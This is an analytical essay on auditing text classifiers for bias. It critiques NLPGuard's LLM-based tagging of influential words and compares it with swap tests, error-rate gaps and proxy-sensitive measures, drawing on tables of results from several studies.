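NLPGuard's prompts don't specify whether the model should tag proxy words. Greco and colleagues consider it a strength that the model tagged "headscarf". But without a rule, which words it tags depends on its own associations, which they acknowledge may be stereotypes. "Church" and "pork" are also related to religion, for example, and the prompts don't specify whether to tag them.

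A broad rule can flag words that a classifier ought to use. *Exposing the Unsaid* (Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that displays biases in text generated by language models, and uses a second model to sort the generated words into categories. The prompt for the second model gives "nurse", "nanny" and "waitress" as examples of female occupations, and "fireman" and "businessman" as examples of male ones. This makes sense for a tool that looks for stereotypes, but in an audit of a classifier that recognises nurses, the same rule would flag the word "nurse".

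An instruction against guessing can reduce unsupported tags, but it can also make the model miss characteristics that are stated in the text. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested whether language models label people's characteristics when the text gives no evidence for them. GPT-5.6 Luna gave unsupported labels for occupation in 17.0% of cases, for age in 14.9% and for country in 6.8%. After the researchers added a one-sentence reminder about people who share a name, all three rates fell to zero, while accuracy on texts with real evidence stayed above 99%. For gender, the reminder increased how often the model declined to answer even when the text stated the answer, from 8.0% to 11.2% of the time. An auditor who adds such an instruction should therefore check that the model still tags words like "woman" and "Muslim".

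It is better to label words that name an attribute separately from words that only suggest one. The audit can then report two flagged shares, and readers who disagree about "headscarf" can use the figure they prefer. Neither figure will include every proxy, since some words reveal a group only through statistical patterns that a tagger can't detect.

Slurs need their own rule because a slur against gay people, for example, refers to sexual orientation but is also good evidence that a comment is toxic. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports that language models used to label abusive text frequently overreact to sensitive terms and mishandle stereotypes. A separate label for slurs would show how much of a toxicity classifier's flagged share comes from words that are valid evidence of toxicity.

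### Adding a category such as social class

The Equality Act doesn't protect social class. Greco and colleagues mention socio-economic status, health, genetic heritage and physical appearance as categories that could be added, and say that this only requires changing the prompt. In the published software, the Llama tagger has a setting for the prompt, but the documentation lists no such setting for the ChatGPT tagger.

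A new definition for social class is easy to write, but the words for social class are often ambiguous. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes a category for economic status with two keywords, "poor" and "rich". One of its example sentences is about helping poor communities in Ghana, and another contains the phrase "has received poor reviews". A sentiment classifier should learn that "poor" is a negative word, but a tagger that has a category for social class and sees only the word may flag it and count a legitimate signal as reliance on class.

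A new category also makes the results harder to compare with earlier results. The share of flagged words can rise simply because more words qualify. If the model has to choose one category per word, it can also put words in the new category that it would otherwise have put in an old one.

### What the reliability score is worth

The model gave "homosexual" a score of 100 and "headscarf" a score of 90, so it may score proxies lower, but two examples are too few to tell. Greco and colleagues don't report whether tags with low scores were wrong more often. Without that check, readers can't assume that nine out of ten tags with a score of 90 are correct.

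An auditor can test the scores by having people tag a sample of words and comparing the error rates at high and low scores. If low-scoring tags contain more errors, the scores can help the auditor choose which words a person should review. They shouldn't determine which words count as flagged, because moving the cutoff would then change the audit's headline figure.

The explanation could be more useful if it came before the category. A language model writes from left to right, so in NLPGuard's format it has already chosen the category when it writes the explanation. Udagawa and colleagues had their model explain how a text used a word before answering, and found that this consistently improved the results.

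### Repeated votes

At a temperature above zero, the same request can produce different answers. NLPGuard's software has functions that combine several votes for a word, but Greco and colleagues don't report asking about each word more than once. In *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol did a similar task, classifying lists of 20 words or word pieces. The researchers ran the same prompt three times, each in a new conversation, and used the majority vote when the answers differed. They also hid their own labels from the model so that the labels couldn't influence its answers.

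Voting reduces random errors but not consistent ones. If a model gives the wrong yes-or-no answer 10% of the time, independently in each run, the majority of three runs is wrong 2.8% of the time. But if the model always tags "black" as a race because the prompt leaves out the sentence, all three votes will agree, and the tag will be wrong wherever the word describes furniture. Changing the wording of the prompt between runs can reveal some consistent errors, and *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* recommends checking labels across several prompts for this reason.

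### Words without context

The main objection to NLPGuard's tagging, which Greco and colleagues raise themselves, is that the model is given each word without the sentence it came from. For example, "black" refers to race in a sentence about which people get hired quickly, but not in "I bought a new black desk."

The ranking gives some protection against this problem, since comments about desks are unlikely to put "black" at the top of a toxic list. But the tagger would also flag "black" on a list from a classifier of furniture reviews, where the word might refer to the colour. Anyone who reused the tag from the released dictionary would make the same mistake.

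In a preliminary experiment, Greco and colleagues repeated the tagging with up to ten sentences of context for each word and found a 75% overlap with the tags for the words alone. Some of the tags contradicted each other, especially when the sentences were long. It is unclear whether the 75% refers to all the words or only to the flagged ones, and Greco and colleagues don't report which tags were more accurate. If it refers to all the words, 100 tags would change on a list of 400, which is more than the 93 words that the tagger flagged on the toxic list. The experiment shows that context affects the tags, but not whether it would raise or lower the flagged share.

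The paper gives two reasons for tagging words without context. Paying people to make thousands of judgements is expensive, and a language model may misunderstand long, complicated prompts. The second reason is weaker now because newer models handle long inputs much better than GPT-3.5-Turbo.

The choice of sentences also matters, and Greco and colleagues don't describe how they chose them. In the earlier example, "black" occurred in 200 comments about colours and 20 about people, and it affected the classifier only in those 20. A random sample of ten comments would include none about people 38% of the time, so the tagger would have no examples of the use that the audit is meant to examine. Choosing the ten comments in which the word has the highest attribution scores avoids this.

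### Tagging words in context

Udagawa and colleagues studied social bias in web text used to train language models. To find sentences about particular groups, they searched for 97 keywords and then had to exclude sentences that used a keyword in another sense. They wrote a short definition for each keyword, such as "a person who is economically poor". They then gave a language model, Mixtral, each sentence with its keyword and definition, and asked whether the keyword had that meaning in the sentence.

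The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "unsure". "No" covered references to animals, objects and events, and "unsure" covered unclear, indirect or implicit references. Only "yes" answers counted. Under this rule, "Asian" counts in "Asian visitors" but not in "Asian cuisine", and "Christian" counts when it describes a believer but not when it is a photographer's first name. "Headscarf" would probably not count, because it refers to religion only indirectly.

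This rule is stricter than NLPGuard's, and too strict for some audits. If a classifier of restaurant reviews gives lower scores to texts containing "Asian", an auditor would want to know, even if every sentence is about food. The method also needs its keywords in advance, and the 97 include none for age or marital status. But an auditor could combine it with NLPGuard's method, taking the keywords from the ranked list and the categories from the first round of tagging. The model would then have a narrower task, such as deciding whether a given sentence uses "black" to refer to a person's race.

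Udagawa and colleagues used Mixtral to label 1,000 sentences per keyword, then trained a much smaller model on those labels to make the method practical for millions of sentences. Agreement between the small model and Mixtral was about as high as agreement between human coders, although the small model still had trouble with several keywords.

The tool built by Pelossi and colleagues uses a language model instead of a fixed list of keywords. It sends the model whole phrases, and the model sorts the words in each phrase into categories. For example, "worker" goes under female occupations in "social worker" and under sexual labour in "sex worker". All the words in a compound get the same category. The tool then treats a word with two categories as two separate entries, such as a river "bank" and a financial "bank".

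The same idea would improve a ranked word list. If the auditor separates the two senses of "black" before averaging, comments about colours no longer lower the score of "black" as a word for race. In the example with 220 comments, that sense would keep its score of 0.4 and could reach the top of the list.

Other parts of the tool are less suitable for an audit. It sends only nouns, adjectives and proper names to the model, so it would miss "she" and "her". Users can correct a wrong category, and the tool adds the correction to later prompts, but the model may not always follow it. Pelossi and colleagues tested the tool in case studies and with seven students, but didn't measure how accurate the categories were. They warn that any biases in the model that assigns the categories will carry over into the results.

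Ratzlaff and colleagues show that the counting method can greatly change the result. They had GPT-4o read whole descriptions. They also counted two-word phrases that began with a word from a list, after checking the most frequent phrases by hand to remove unrelated meanings. For one model's descriptions of one set of photographs, the phrase count found 635 mentions of race per 1,000 descriptions, while GPT-4o found 21. For gender, the phrase count found 439 and GPT-4o found 1,095. Ratzlaff and colleagues don't explain these gaps. Colour words that the manual check missed may have raised the count for race, and the list may have lacked some of the words for gender.

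Tagging words in context takes more requests than tagging them alone. Ten sentences for each of 400 words make 4,000 requests, which would take about an hour and a half at NLPGuard's speed if sent one at a time. Tagging in context also sends people's sentences, not just single words, to whoever runs the model. For confidential texts such as job applications, an auditor can avoid this by running a downloadable model on their own computers.

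### A specification for tagging

An auditor could combine the better parts of these methods as follows.

1. Before looking at the ranked list, write a definition for each category and decide how to treat proxy words and slurs. Add any further categories, such as social class, at this stage.

2. Make a list of ambiguous words, such as "black", "white", "blind", "straight" and "poor". Sort their occurrences by meaning before computing the global word scores, and rank each meaning as a separate entry.

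3. For every word on the ranked list, select the ten texts in which it has the highest attribution scores, or all of them if there are fewer. Use the sentence around the word, plus its neighbours if the meaning is unclear.

4. Send each sentence to the model in a new conversation, together with the definitions. Don't reveal the word's rank or the class that the classifier predicted. The request could read:

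> Explain briefly what the marked word refers to in this sentence. Then choose one answer: the word names a protected attribute of a person or group; it suggests one without naming it; it does neither; or the sentence does not make this clear. If it names or suggests an attribute, list every category that applies. State separately whether the word is a slur.

5. Have the software enforce a fixed output format, and repeat any request whose answer it can't read. A missing answer must not count as "none".

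6. Run the procedure three times, with different wording in one of the runs, and take the majority answer for each sentence. If all three answers differ, record the sentence as unclear.

7. Flag a word if it names a protected attribute in more than half of its sentences. Count words that only suggest an attribute separately, and report how many of the flagged words are slurs.

8. Have a person check all the flagged words, all the words with mixed or unclear answers, and a random sample of the rest. Store the corrections as fixed tags that the software applies directly.

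9. Publish the tagged list with the prompts, the exact version of the model, the date and the settings. Describe each flagged word as a reason for further testing. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which presents an automated search for attributes that shift language models' decisions, likewise treats what it detects as a candidate for further audit and not as a finding of discrimination.

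## What the audits have found, and the case for them

Once every word on a ranked list has a tag, an auditor can count the flagged words and see which attributes they refer to. Greco and colleagues did this for a toxicity classifier, a sentiment classifier and several occupation classifiers, then changed the training data and counted again. They consider it a fault in itself for a classifier to depend on protected attributes, and argue that hiring systems must exclude words that refer to those attributes to prevent unlawful discrimination. Their example is an Amazon recruitment tool that learned to downgrade CVs containing the word "women".

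### The case for auditing words

An auditor who compares error rates needs to know the correct label for each text and which group it concerns, and such data are scarce. The biographies that Greco and colleagues used come with each person's gender but not their religion, age or disability, and the company reviews had no toxicity labels. A word-list audit works in both cases because it needs only the classifier and some texts. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022) makes a similar case for a test of how a toxicity classifier uses positive and negative sentiment. The test uses existing word lists and doesn't need texts labelled as toxic or harmless. It showed that even positive sentiment can raise the toxicity score when a text is about certain marginalised groups. But the paper warns that a classifier can pass such a test and still be unfair. A classifier with a low flagged share can also be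 unfair.

The audit also covers all nine categories of the Equality Act, while most earlier methods handle one at a time. Greco and colleagues suggest that it could help with intersectional bias, which affects people who belong to two groups, such as black women. This is doubtful, because a list of single words has separate scores for "black" and "women" and can't show how the classifier treats black women.

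Automation makes the audit practical to repeat. Greco and colleagues released software for classifiers built with HuggingFace, a widely used library. For the nurse classifier, the whole procedure, including changes to the training data, took 35 minutes, and retraining took another hour and a half.

Finally, the audit shows developers which words to fix, whereas a gap in error rates shows only that something is wrong for a group. Because the words are tagged by category, developers can also act on some categories and leave others alone, for instance when a task requires words about disability.

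Cai, Wunder and colleagues (2022), in *Power of Explanations*, had already argued for taking the list from the classifier. They found that a manual list for hate speech detection left out neutral names of groups that pushed BERT towards the hateful class, and included other words that had less effect. Their own method looks for suspicious words during training. For each word w, it computes

false positive proportion of w = FP_w / (all texts that contain w)

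where FP_w is the number of harmless texts containing w that the classifier labels hateful. A word can have a high proportion just because it always occurs together with the word that causes the errors, so the method then computes attribution scores for the suspicious words, about 0.2% of the vocabulary, and keeps those with high scores. This ties each listed word to actual mistakes, but it requires labelled texts. NLPGuard doesn't, and so it can't distinguish a word that causes mistakes from one that helps the classifier to be right.

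### Flagged shares for three kinds of classifier

All the classifiers that Greco and colleagues audited are versions of BERT. Integrated Gradients supplied the attribution scores and GPT-3.5-Turbo the tags.

| Classifier and class | Texts | Flagged words | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Wikipedia comments | 93 of 400 | 23% |
| Toxicity | Company reviews | 76 of 400 | 19% |
| Sentiment, negative | Posts about India's 2019 election | 16 of 200 | 8% |
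| Sentiment, positive | Posts about India's 2019 election | 11 of 200 | 5.5% |
| Nurse | Biographies | 43 of 400 | 11% |
| Journalist | Biographies | 32 of 400 | 8% |
| Physician | Biographies | 24 of 400 | 6% |
| Attorney | Biographies | 18 of 400 | 4.5% |

The toxicity classifier was trained on Wikipedia comments, so the audit also ran it on a different kind of text, 439,163 reviews of American employers from 2008 to 2020. It labelled 7,224 of them (1.6%) toxic. The flagged share was only slightly lower than for Wikipedia, which suggests that the classifier relies on identity words even in text unlike its training data.

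The lower shares are harder to interpret without a baseline. If the 3.6% share in the dictionary of Greco and colleagues is typical, 400 words picked at random would include about 14 flagged words. The attorney classifier's list has 18, so it is weak evidence that the classifier relies especially on protected attributes, while the toxicity lists are far above the baseline. The figures also depend on the tagger. One expert flagged 72 of the 400 words from Wikipedia, and another flagged 66.

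Only 11 of the 43 flagged words for nurses concern gender, including "she" and "her". Some of the other 32 may describe the work, since nurses' biographies can mention maternity wards or elderly patients. The physician and attorney lists each contain two gender words, the journalist list contains three, and the professor list contains none. A few gender words may still have a large effect, because a pronoun counts as one word but can occur in almost every biography.

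### Retraining and counting again

An auditor can use the flagged words to repair a classifier and then repeat the audit to see whether the repair worked. Greco and colleagues changed the toxicity training data so that a classifier would learn less from the 93 flagged words, and trained BERT on the result. The new classifier labelled the same Wikipedia comments, and they made and tagged a new list of 400 words from its predictions. They tried five ways of changing the data:

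| Change to the training data | Flagged words (of 400) | Of these, flagged on the first list | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 93 | 93 | 0.815 |
| Delete every text with a flagged word | 37 | 16 | 0.816 |
| Delete only the flagged words | 40 | 21 | 0.828 |
| Replace each with a more general word | 51 | 32 | 0.812 |
| Replace each with a similar word | 56 | 36 | 0.812 |
| Add five copies of each text, each with a different similar word | 80 | 50 | 0.783 |

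F1 here is the average of the scores for the toxic and non-toxic classes. Deleting worked better than replacing, perhaps because a replacement can itself refer to a protected attribute. A program that looks for a word similar to "muslim", for example, might choose "islamic". Deleting whole texts removed about 6,000 of the 159,571 training examples. This would be impractical for biographies, since most contain "he" or "she", so Greco and colleagues deleted only words from those.

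Both kinds of deletion reduced the number of harmless texts that the classifier labelled toxic, with little loss of accuracy. Greco and colleagues also ran one of the retrained classifiers on the four sentences about a city and a marriage bill that the original classifier had labelled toxic. The three harmless sentences scored between 0.00 and 0.16, while the one with profanity aimed at the city still scored 0.98.

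The original classifier came ready-made from the Detoxify library, while Greco and colleagues trained the five new ones themselves, and they don't report training a control on the unchanged data. Cai and colleagues note that even a different random seed can change the biases a model learns, so some of the drop from 93 flagged words could come from retraining alone. Retraining probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the new classifiers had the same training settings and still ranged from 37 to 80.

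For the company reviews, deleting texts cut the number of flagged words from 76 to 16, and deleting words cut it to 19. F1 rose slightly, to about 0.82, but Greco and colleagues measured it on Wikipedia comments because the reviews had no labels. The score therefore doesn't show how well the retrained classifiers find toxic reviews.

### New flagged words replace old ones

Deleting texts removed 77 of the 93 originally flagged words from the Wikipedia list, but 21 new ones appeared. This replacement was clearer in the sentiment classifier. When Greco and colleagues deleted the 16 flagged words from the negative training texts, only 2 of them remained on the new negative list, but 14 new ones appeared, so the total was still 16. The positive list also had 11 flagged words before and after, with only 2 in common. Deleting whole texts instead reduced the negative total to 8 and the positive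 total to 5. F1 stayed at 0.96 in every case.

The difference between the two methods may be due to the words that remain. A post about an election can mention several religious groups. If a program deletes only "muslims" from it, the classifier can still associate "hindus" with negative posts, whereas deleting the whole post removes both words.

A newly flagged word doesn't always mean the classifier has learned something new. The list has a fixed length, so when some words drop out, others move up from just below the cutoff. A word that ranked 205th in the first audit and 195th in the second would count as new even if its score had not changed. Auditors could tell the two cases apart by publishing each flagged word's scores from before and after retraining, even if the word was below the cutoff in one of the audits.

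Cai and colleagues found that correcting a model's use of single words indirectly affects words with similar meanings, and that correcting too many words can reduce accuracy. A developer therefore has to audit the classifier again after each round of corrections.

### Comparison with two other repairs

For the occupation classifiers, Greco and colleagues compared word deletion with two methods that change the model instead of the data. Iterative Null-space Projection (INLP) uses texts labelled by gender to train a simple model that predicts gender from BERT's internal representation of a text. It then removes the information that model used, and repeats the process several times. Entropy-based Attention Regularization (EAR) adds a term to the training objective that discourages the network from concentrating on a few words. EAR needs no such labels or word list, but the developer can't choose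 which categories it affects.

| Classifier | Gender words: original | Word deletion | INLP | EAR | All flagged words: original | Word deletion | EAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 11 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 43 | 27 | 27 |
| Attorney | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 18 | 8 | 11 |
| Journalist | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 32 | 18 | 21 |
| Physician | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 24 | 16 | 28 |

Greco and colleagues report that word deletion cut gender words by 79% on average, but this figure averages four percentages, two of which come from lists with only two gender words. The total number of gender words fell from 18 to 4 with word deletion, to 4 with INLP and to 6 with EAR. For journalists, word deletion did worst. These differences are too small to rank the methods. Word deletion has a clearer advantage across all categories together, reducing the total from 117 to 69, compared with 87 for EAR. The physician classifier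 had more flagged words after EAR than before.

INLP looks much worse on accuracy. Word deletion and EAR kept F1 within 0.01 of the original, while INLP lowered it by 0.11 to 0.36. The paper's text gives INLP's average loss as 10%, but the F1 scores in its results table imply about 22 points. The comparison is uneven because Greco and colleagues followed INLP's usual recipe and trained only a final layer on top of a frozen BERT, whereas they trained the whole network for the other classifiers. Some of the loss may come from freezing BERT rather than from removing gender information. Training a frozen BERT without INLP would have shown how much.

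### The circularity objection

Greco and colleagues use the flagged words to decide what to delete, and then count flagged words again to judge whether the classifier has become fairer. Both steps use the same explainer and tagger, so a word they miss is neither deleted nor counted. Suppose an occupation classifier favours men partly because of the word "fraternity", which the tagger doesn't flag. If the retrained classifier relies more heavily on "fraternity" because "he" is gone, the share of flagged words falls even though the classifier still favours men as much as before.

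The second count is still somewhat informative because it comes from a new classifier and nothing in the procedure forces it to be lower, as the sentiment results show. This leaves open whether a lower count means fairer treatment.

Wang and colleagues tested whether attribution scores could identify the fairest of several versions of a hate speech classifier, some of which they had tried to make fairer. They ranked the versions by the average size of the scores on identity words, then checked this ranking against how much each version's predictions changed under counterfactual swaps. No explanation method consistently did as well as running swaps on a separate set of texts. Wang and colleagues suspect that attempts to remove bias also change how the scores behave, which makes scores from different versions hard to compare. This is a reason for caution when comparing the flagged share before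 and after retraining, although that share counts words on a list instead of averaging their scores.

They also retrained classifiers with a penalty on the attribution scores of identity words. Afterwards, attention-based scores (which use the weight the network gives each word as it processes a text) were much worse at identifying the predictions that changed under swaps, especially when the penalty was also based on attention. Integrated Gradients became less useful after penalties based on gradients. Occlusion, which removes a word and measures the change in the output, remained useful. NLPGuard edits the training data instead of penalising the scores directly, so its explainer may be less affected, but an auditor could easily use occlusion for the second count as a precaution.

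The penalties consistently narrowed the gaps in false negative rates between groups and improved several other measures. These results are based on error rates and swaps, which don't depend on the explainer, so they show that explanation scores can guide a useful repair. However, Wang and colleagues set the strength of each penalty by measuring fairness on validation data, which a developer who looks only at flagged words could not do.

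Other repairs have failed such outside checks. *On Bias and Fairness in NLP* (2023) reports swap tests for gender, race and religion on toxicity classifiers built from three language models. Training on texts with swapped identities made the classifiers fairer in most cases, but another way of rebalancing the training data improved fairness in only one of the nine combinations of model and attribute and worsened it in at least six. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019) reports that removing gender bias from the numbers that represent words can make a classifier less fair.

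An independent check of NLPGuard would need identity words from another source, such as a handmade list, and a measure that doesn't use attribution scores. Greco and colleagues had correct labels for about 64,000 of the Wikipedia test comments. They could have taken the harmless comments that mention a group and compared how often the original and retrained classifiers labelled them toxic. The check should include words that were not on the deletion list, since the retrained classifier may rely on those instead. It should also cover real attacks on the same groups, because a classifier that has learned to ignore "gay" may miss some of them. The study also lacked a control, which retraining on unchanged data would provide. The four example sentences and the overall drop in false positives suggest an improvement, but four sentences are too few, and the overall drop isn't broken down by group.

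### Lists that people read

In other studies, researchers read the ranked words themselves. In *An Explainable Approach to Understanding Gender Stereotype Text*, Jeyaraj and Delany (2024) trained BERT to recognise texts that express gender stereotypes. They kept the three most influential words in each text and separated the explicitly gendered ones by hand. For "She liked to bake cookies and pies all day", the top words were "she", "liked" and "bake". Of the word types they compared, nouns were the most common in the texts, but adjectives and verbs influenced the predictions more. Words linked to male stereotypes were more positive than those linked to female ones.

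Their ranking formula is questionable, however:

influence of a word = attention score / SHAP value

Dividing the attention score by the SHAP value favours words that contribute little. If two words both have an attention score of 0.2, the one with a SHAP value of 0.4 gets an influence of 0.5, and the one with a SHAP value of 0.01 gets 20. The top three may therefore include words with SHAP values near zero.

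Jeyaraj and Delany's reading of their results shows another risk, that of explaining patterns after the fact. Gendered words in stereotypical texts more often concerned men, which they attribute to traditional portrayals of men as powerful. In texts that went against stereotypes, such words more often concerned women, which they attribute to growing awareness of bias. Both explanations are plausible, but the word lists don't support either one over the alternatives. Choosing fixed categories in advance leaves less room for this kind of explanation.

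In a follow-up, *Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations*, Jeyaraj and Delany (2025) asked three people per text to highlight the words that made it a stereotype. They compared the words that at least two people chose with the top words from four explanation methods. The overlap (shared words divided by all words on either list) was between 32% and 38%, and the best combination of methods reached 38.24%. For hate speech, where insults stand out, the overlap was between 44% and 65%. Low overlap doesn't prove that the explanations are wrong, since a classifier may rely on different words than people do.

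More than 95% of the influential words were not explicitly gendered, and pronouns rarely appeared among them. Pronouns were rare partly because Jeyaraj and Delany ignored the scores of stop words, which usually include "he" and "she". The 95% figure may depend on whether repeated words are counted once or every time. Of the words that all three people highlighted, 87% were reportedly not gendered, yet "woman", "men", "man" and "male" made up 84% of the highlights. Both figures can be right only if the 87% is a share of distinct words. A flagged share is also a share of distinct words, so it can be low even when a few identity words account for most occurrences.

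Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, looked for words that reveal gender indirectly. They collected 8,992 letters for applicants to an American training programme for anaesthetists, replaced names with placeholders, and changed "he" to "she", "father" to "mother" and so on. They then trained three models to predict each applicant's gender from the edited letters. To rank the words, they averaged each word's SHAP values across letters, dropped words that occurred fewer than 20 times, and took the top ten nouns, verbs and adjectives for each gender. For one model, Llama 2, they used only 100 letters to save computing time.

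Words that pointed to women included "humanitarian", "delightful", "wonderful" and "children". Those that pointed to men included "respectful", "military", "combat" and "humble". A tagger that looks for words naming a protected attribute would flag few of these, so the study found proxies that NLPGuard would probably miss. It could find them because its models predicted gender itself, which requires gender labels. These words reveal gender in the letters, but a classifier that selects applicants might not use them.

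The signal was weak. The best model, DistilBERT, was right 63% of the time, but 69% of the letters were about men, so always guessing "male" would have been right more often. The average of the F1 scores for the two genders, a fairer measure, was 0.577, compared with about 0.48 for tossing a coin.

Alexander and colleagues then masked the listed words and retrained the models, which tests the list without a second round of explanations. DistilBERT's F1 fell to 0.55, and the F1 of RoBERTa, another relative of BERT, fell from 0.553 to 0.55. With about 900 test letters, changes this small could be due to chance. Llama 2's F1 fell much further, to 0.408, but this is exactly the score for labelling every letter male, so the model had probably stopped distinguishing the letters. Masking words chosen by comparing word frequencies, without a classifier, had a smaller effect on DistilBERT and a larger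 one on RoBERTa, so the explanation scores were not clearly better than counting words.

Results for single words also conflicted. Masking "leadership" changed DistilBERT's prediction from male to female about nine times and from female to male three times, so Alexander and colleagues treat it as a male cue. In their frequency comparison, however, the word was more typical of letters about women.

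They are also wary of deleting the words they found, because "humanitarian", for example, may describe work an applicant did that a selection committee ought to know about. Because they had no data on who was admitted, they could not tell whether any of these words affected an applicant's chances.

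## The case for testing the classifier's outputs instead

People who prefer to test outputs judge a classifier mainly by how its decisions affect applicants. A wrongful rejection harms an applicant even if the classifier never used the word "woman".

Suppose a recruiter's classifier gives lower scores to CVs that mention part-time work, which cuts those applicants' chance of an interview from 60% to 30%. Suppose also that 30% of women's CVs and 5% of men's mention it. If all the applicants are equally qualified and the classifier otherwise treats men and women the same, 51% of the women get an interview, compared with 58.5% of the men. Yet the classifier's flagged share could be zero, because "part-time" does not name a protected attribute.

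The flagged share can also overstate a problem. In some occupations, De-Arteaga and colleagues' neural network used the word "women", but its error rates for men and women differed little. An auditor with only the word list would still report a problem in those occupations.

### Swapping words and comparing error rates

In Garg and colleagues' swap test, a program replaces an identity term in a comment with each of the other terms on a list. With a list of 50 terms, a comment that contains one of them has 49 swapped versions, and comments without any of the terms can't be swapped. The auditor scores the original and the swapped versions and averages the differences. Nobody has to label the comments or know who wrote them.

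In longer texts, changing only the pronouns can alter more than a person's sex. If a program changes "she" to "he" and "her" to "his" in a biography that mentions "her husband", the result describes a man with a husband. A change in the classifier's score could then be due to sex or to sexual orientation. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* therefore proposes changing several sensitive words in a text together.

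A swap test would not find the problem with the CVs, because "part-time" is not an identity word and has no counterpart for the other sex. Garg and colleagues call their swaps a narrow class of counterfactuals that reveals only some of the possible problems. Swap tests, like word-list audits, can therefore miss a classifier's reliance on proxies.

Comparing error rates would find the problem, whichever words cause it. For every occupation, the auditor computes the true positive rate, which is the share of people in the occupation whom the classifier recognises, separately for women and men. In *Social Norm Bias*, Cheng and colleagues combine the differences into one figure:

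gap for occupation c = true positive rate for women − true positive rate for men

overall gap = √[ (gap₁² + gap₂² + … + gapₙ²) / n ]

where n is the number of occupations. Squaring prevents a gap that favours women in one occupation from cancelling out a gap that favours men in another, and it gives large gaps more weight. Two occupations with gaps of 2 and 16 points have an overall gap of 11.4 points, although the plain average is 9.

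Error rates are uncertain for small groups. If the test data include 50 female surgeons and the classifier recognises half of them, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. Testing could easily miss a real gap in error rates for a small religion or an uncommon disability.

### Weighting words by what they reveal

Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, developed a measure that covers proxy words without a handmade list. They train a second model to predict gender from the same kind of texts, and use it to estimate how much each word reveals about gender. They then measure how strongly the classifier reacts to each word, and give more weight to the reactions to revealing words:

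P = Σₖ Σᵢ wₖ × |∂fₖ / ∂xᵢ| × vᵢ

Here fₖ is the classifier's probability for class k, and xᵢ is one of the numbers that represent the words. The middle term is the size of the gradient for xᵢ. The weight wₖ is the same for every class. The weights vᵢ add up to 1, and vᵢ is larger if the gender model reacts strongly to xᵢ.

Suppose a biography mentions that "she" plays volleyball. In this invented example, the gender model gives "she" a weight of 0.6, "volleyball" 0.3 and the remaining words 0.1 in total. If the occupation classifier's respective reactions are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.40, the score is 0.03 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.13. A measure that covered only "she" would give 0.05 and miss the classifier's stronger reaction to "volleyball".

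To test the measure, Krishna and colleagues showed people 900 biographies with a predicted occupation, and 900 comments with a predicted toxicity label. At least three people judged whether each prediction looked biased. The table shows how closely several measures matched the majority's judgement, where 1 would be a perfect correlation:

| Measure | Biographies | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all words weighted equally | 0.206 | 0.117 |
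| Counterfactual swap | 0.326 | 0.214 |
| Sensitivity, only words on a gender list | 0.340 | 0.227 |
| Sensitivity, weights from the gender model | 0.397 | 0.358 |
| The same, multiplied by the word embeddings | 0.441 | 0.374 |

The measure based on a gender list performed only slightly better than swaps. Most of the improvement came from the gender model, which suggests that words outside the list affect how people perceive bias. However, the judges saw only the text and the prediction, so they could not know whether gender had influenced the classifier. They agreed only moderately, and they judged only wrong predictions. A wrong prediction that fits a stereotype, such as "nurse" for a female dentist, can look biased even if gender did not cause it.

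The measure also uses plain gradients from inside the classifier, so it is not purely a test of outputs, and it has the weakness that Integrated Gradients was designed to avoid. It needs gender labels to train the second model, and Krishna and colleagues found that it works less well when that model is biased. They recommend it only for comparing classifiers with the same inputs and classes, because a score of 0.13 has no clear meaning by itself.

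Krishna and colleagues proved that when only protected words have weight, the score is zero if the classifier's output never depends on those words. They call this lack of dependence statistical parity, but the term usually means that a classifier selects members of each group at the same rate. The classifier in the CV example could ignore every protected word and still select fewer women.

### Evidence that proxies matter

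Cheng and colleagues tested whether occupation classifiers still favour certain kinds of women after developers have equalised the results for men and women. They deleted names, pronouns and titles from biographies and trained a model to score how feminine the remaining text was. They gave men's and women's biographies equal weight in each occupation, so that the model would not just learn that most nurses are women. The model guessed the person's gender correctly 68% of the time.

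They then looked only at women. Among female surgeons, for example, they checked whether the classifier was more confident about those whose biographies read as less feminine. They did this for all 28 occupations, then computed how closely the pattern followed each occupation's share of women. A correlation near 1 means that the more male-dominated an occupation is, the more the classifier favours women with masculine-sounding biographies.

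One remedy sets separate decision thresholds for men and women so that the true positive rates match. It reduced the overall gap to zero but left these correlations unchanged:

| Text representation | Overall gap | Correlation | Correlation without job-related words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Averaged word embeddings | 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| BERT | 0 | 0.46 | −0.04 |

Moving the threshold for all women accepts more of them but does not change their ranking relative to each other. A female surgeon with a feminine-sounding biography still ranks below one whose biography sounds more masculine. This is a problem for audits that use error rates as well as those that use word lists, because a test that compares women with men as groups would pass a classifier that disadvantages some women.

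The last column shows that the finding is weaker for newer classifiers. Cheng and colleagues treated a word as job-related if, for both women and men, it was significantly more common in an occupation's biographies than elsewhere. When they scored femininity without these words, the correlation for BERT disappeared. NLPGuard's audits all concern versions of BERT, but the strongest results in the table come from older types of classifier.

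Cheng and colleagues did not delete words such as "wife" and "mother", so part of the effect may come from words that a tagger would flag. The correlations also show how consistent the pattern is across occupations but give little information about its size. A correlation of 0.85 could occur with a large disadvantage for many women or a small one for a few.

The recommendation letters show more clearly how much information proxies carry. With only the names hidden, Alexander and colleagues' model identified the applicant's gender 99.9% of the time. After they replaced the male words with female ones, the model identified 40% of the women and 74% of the men. The average, about 57%, is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

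In these letters, most of the usable information about gender was in words that a tagger could recognise. Proxies matter more in other texts, such as the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied. There, models still guessed gender correctly about two-thirds of the time after names and pronouns were deleted, although words such as "husband" remained. Neither result shows that a classifier trained for another purpose would use the leftover clues.

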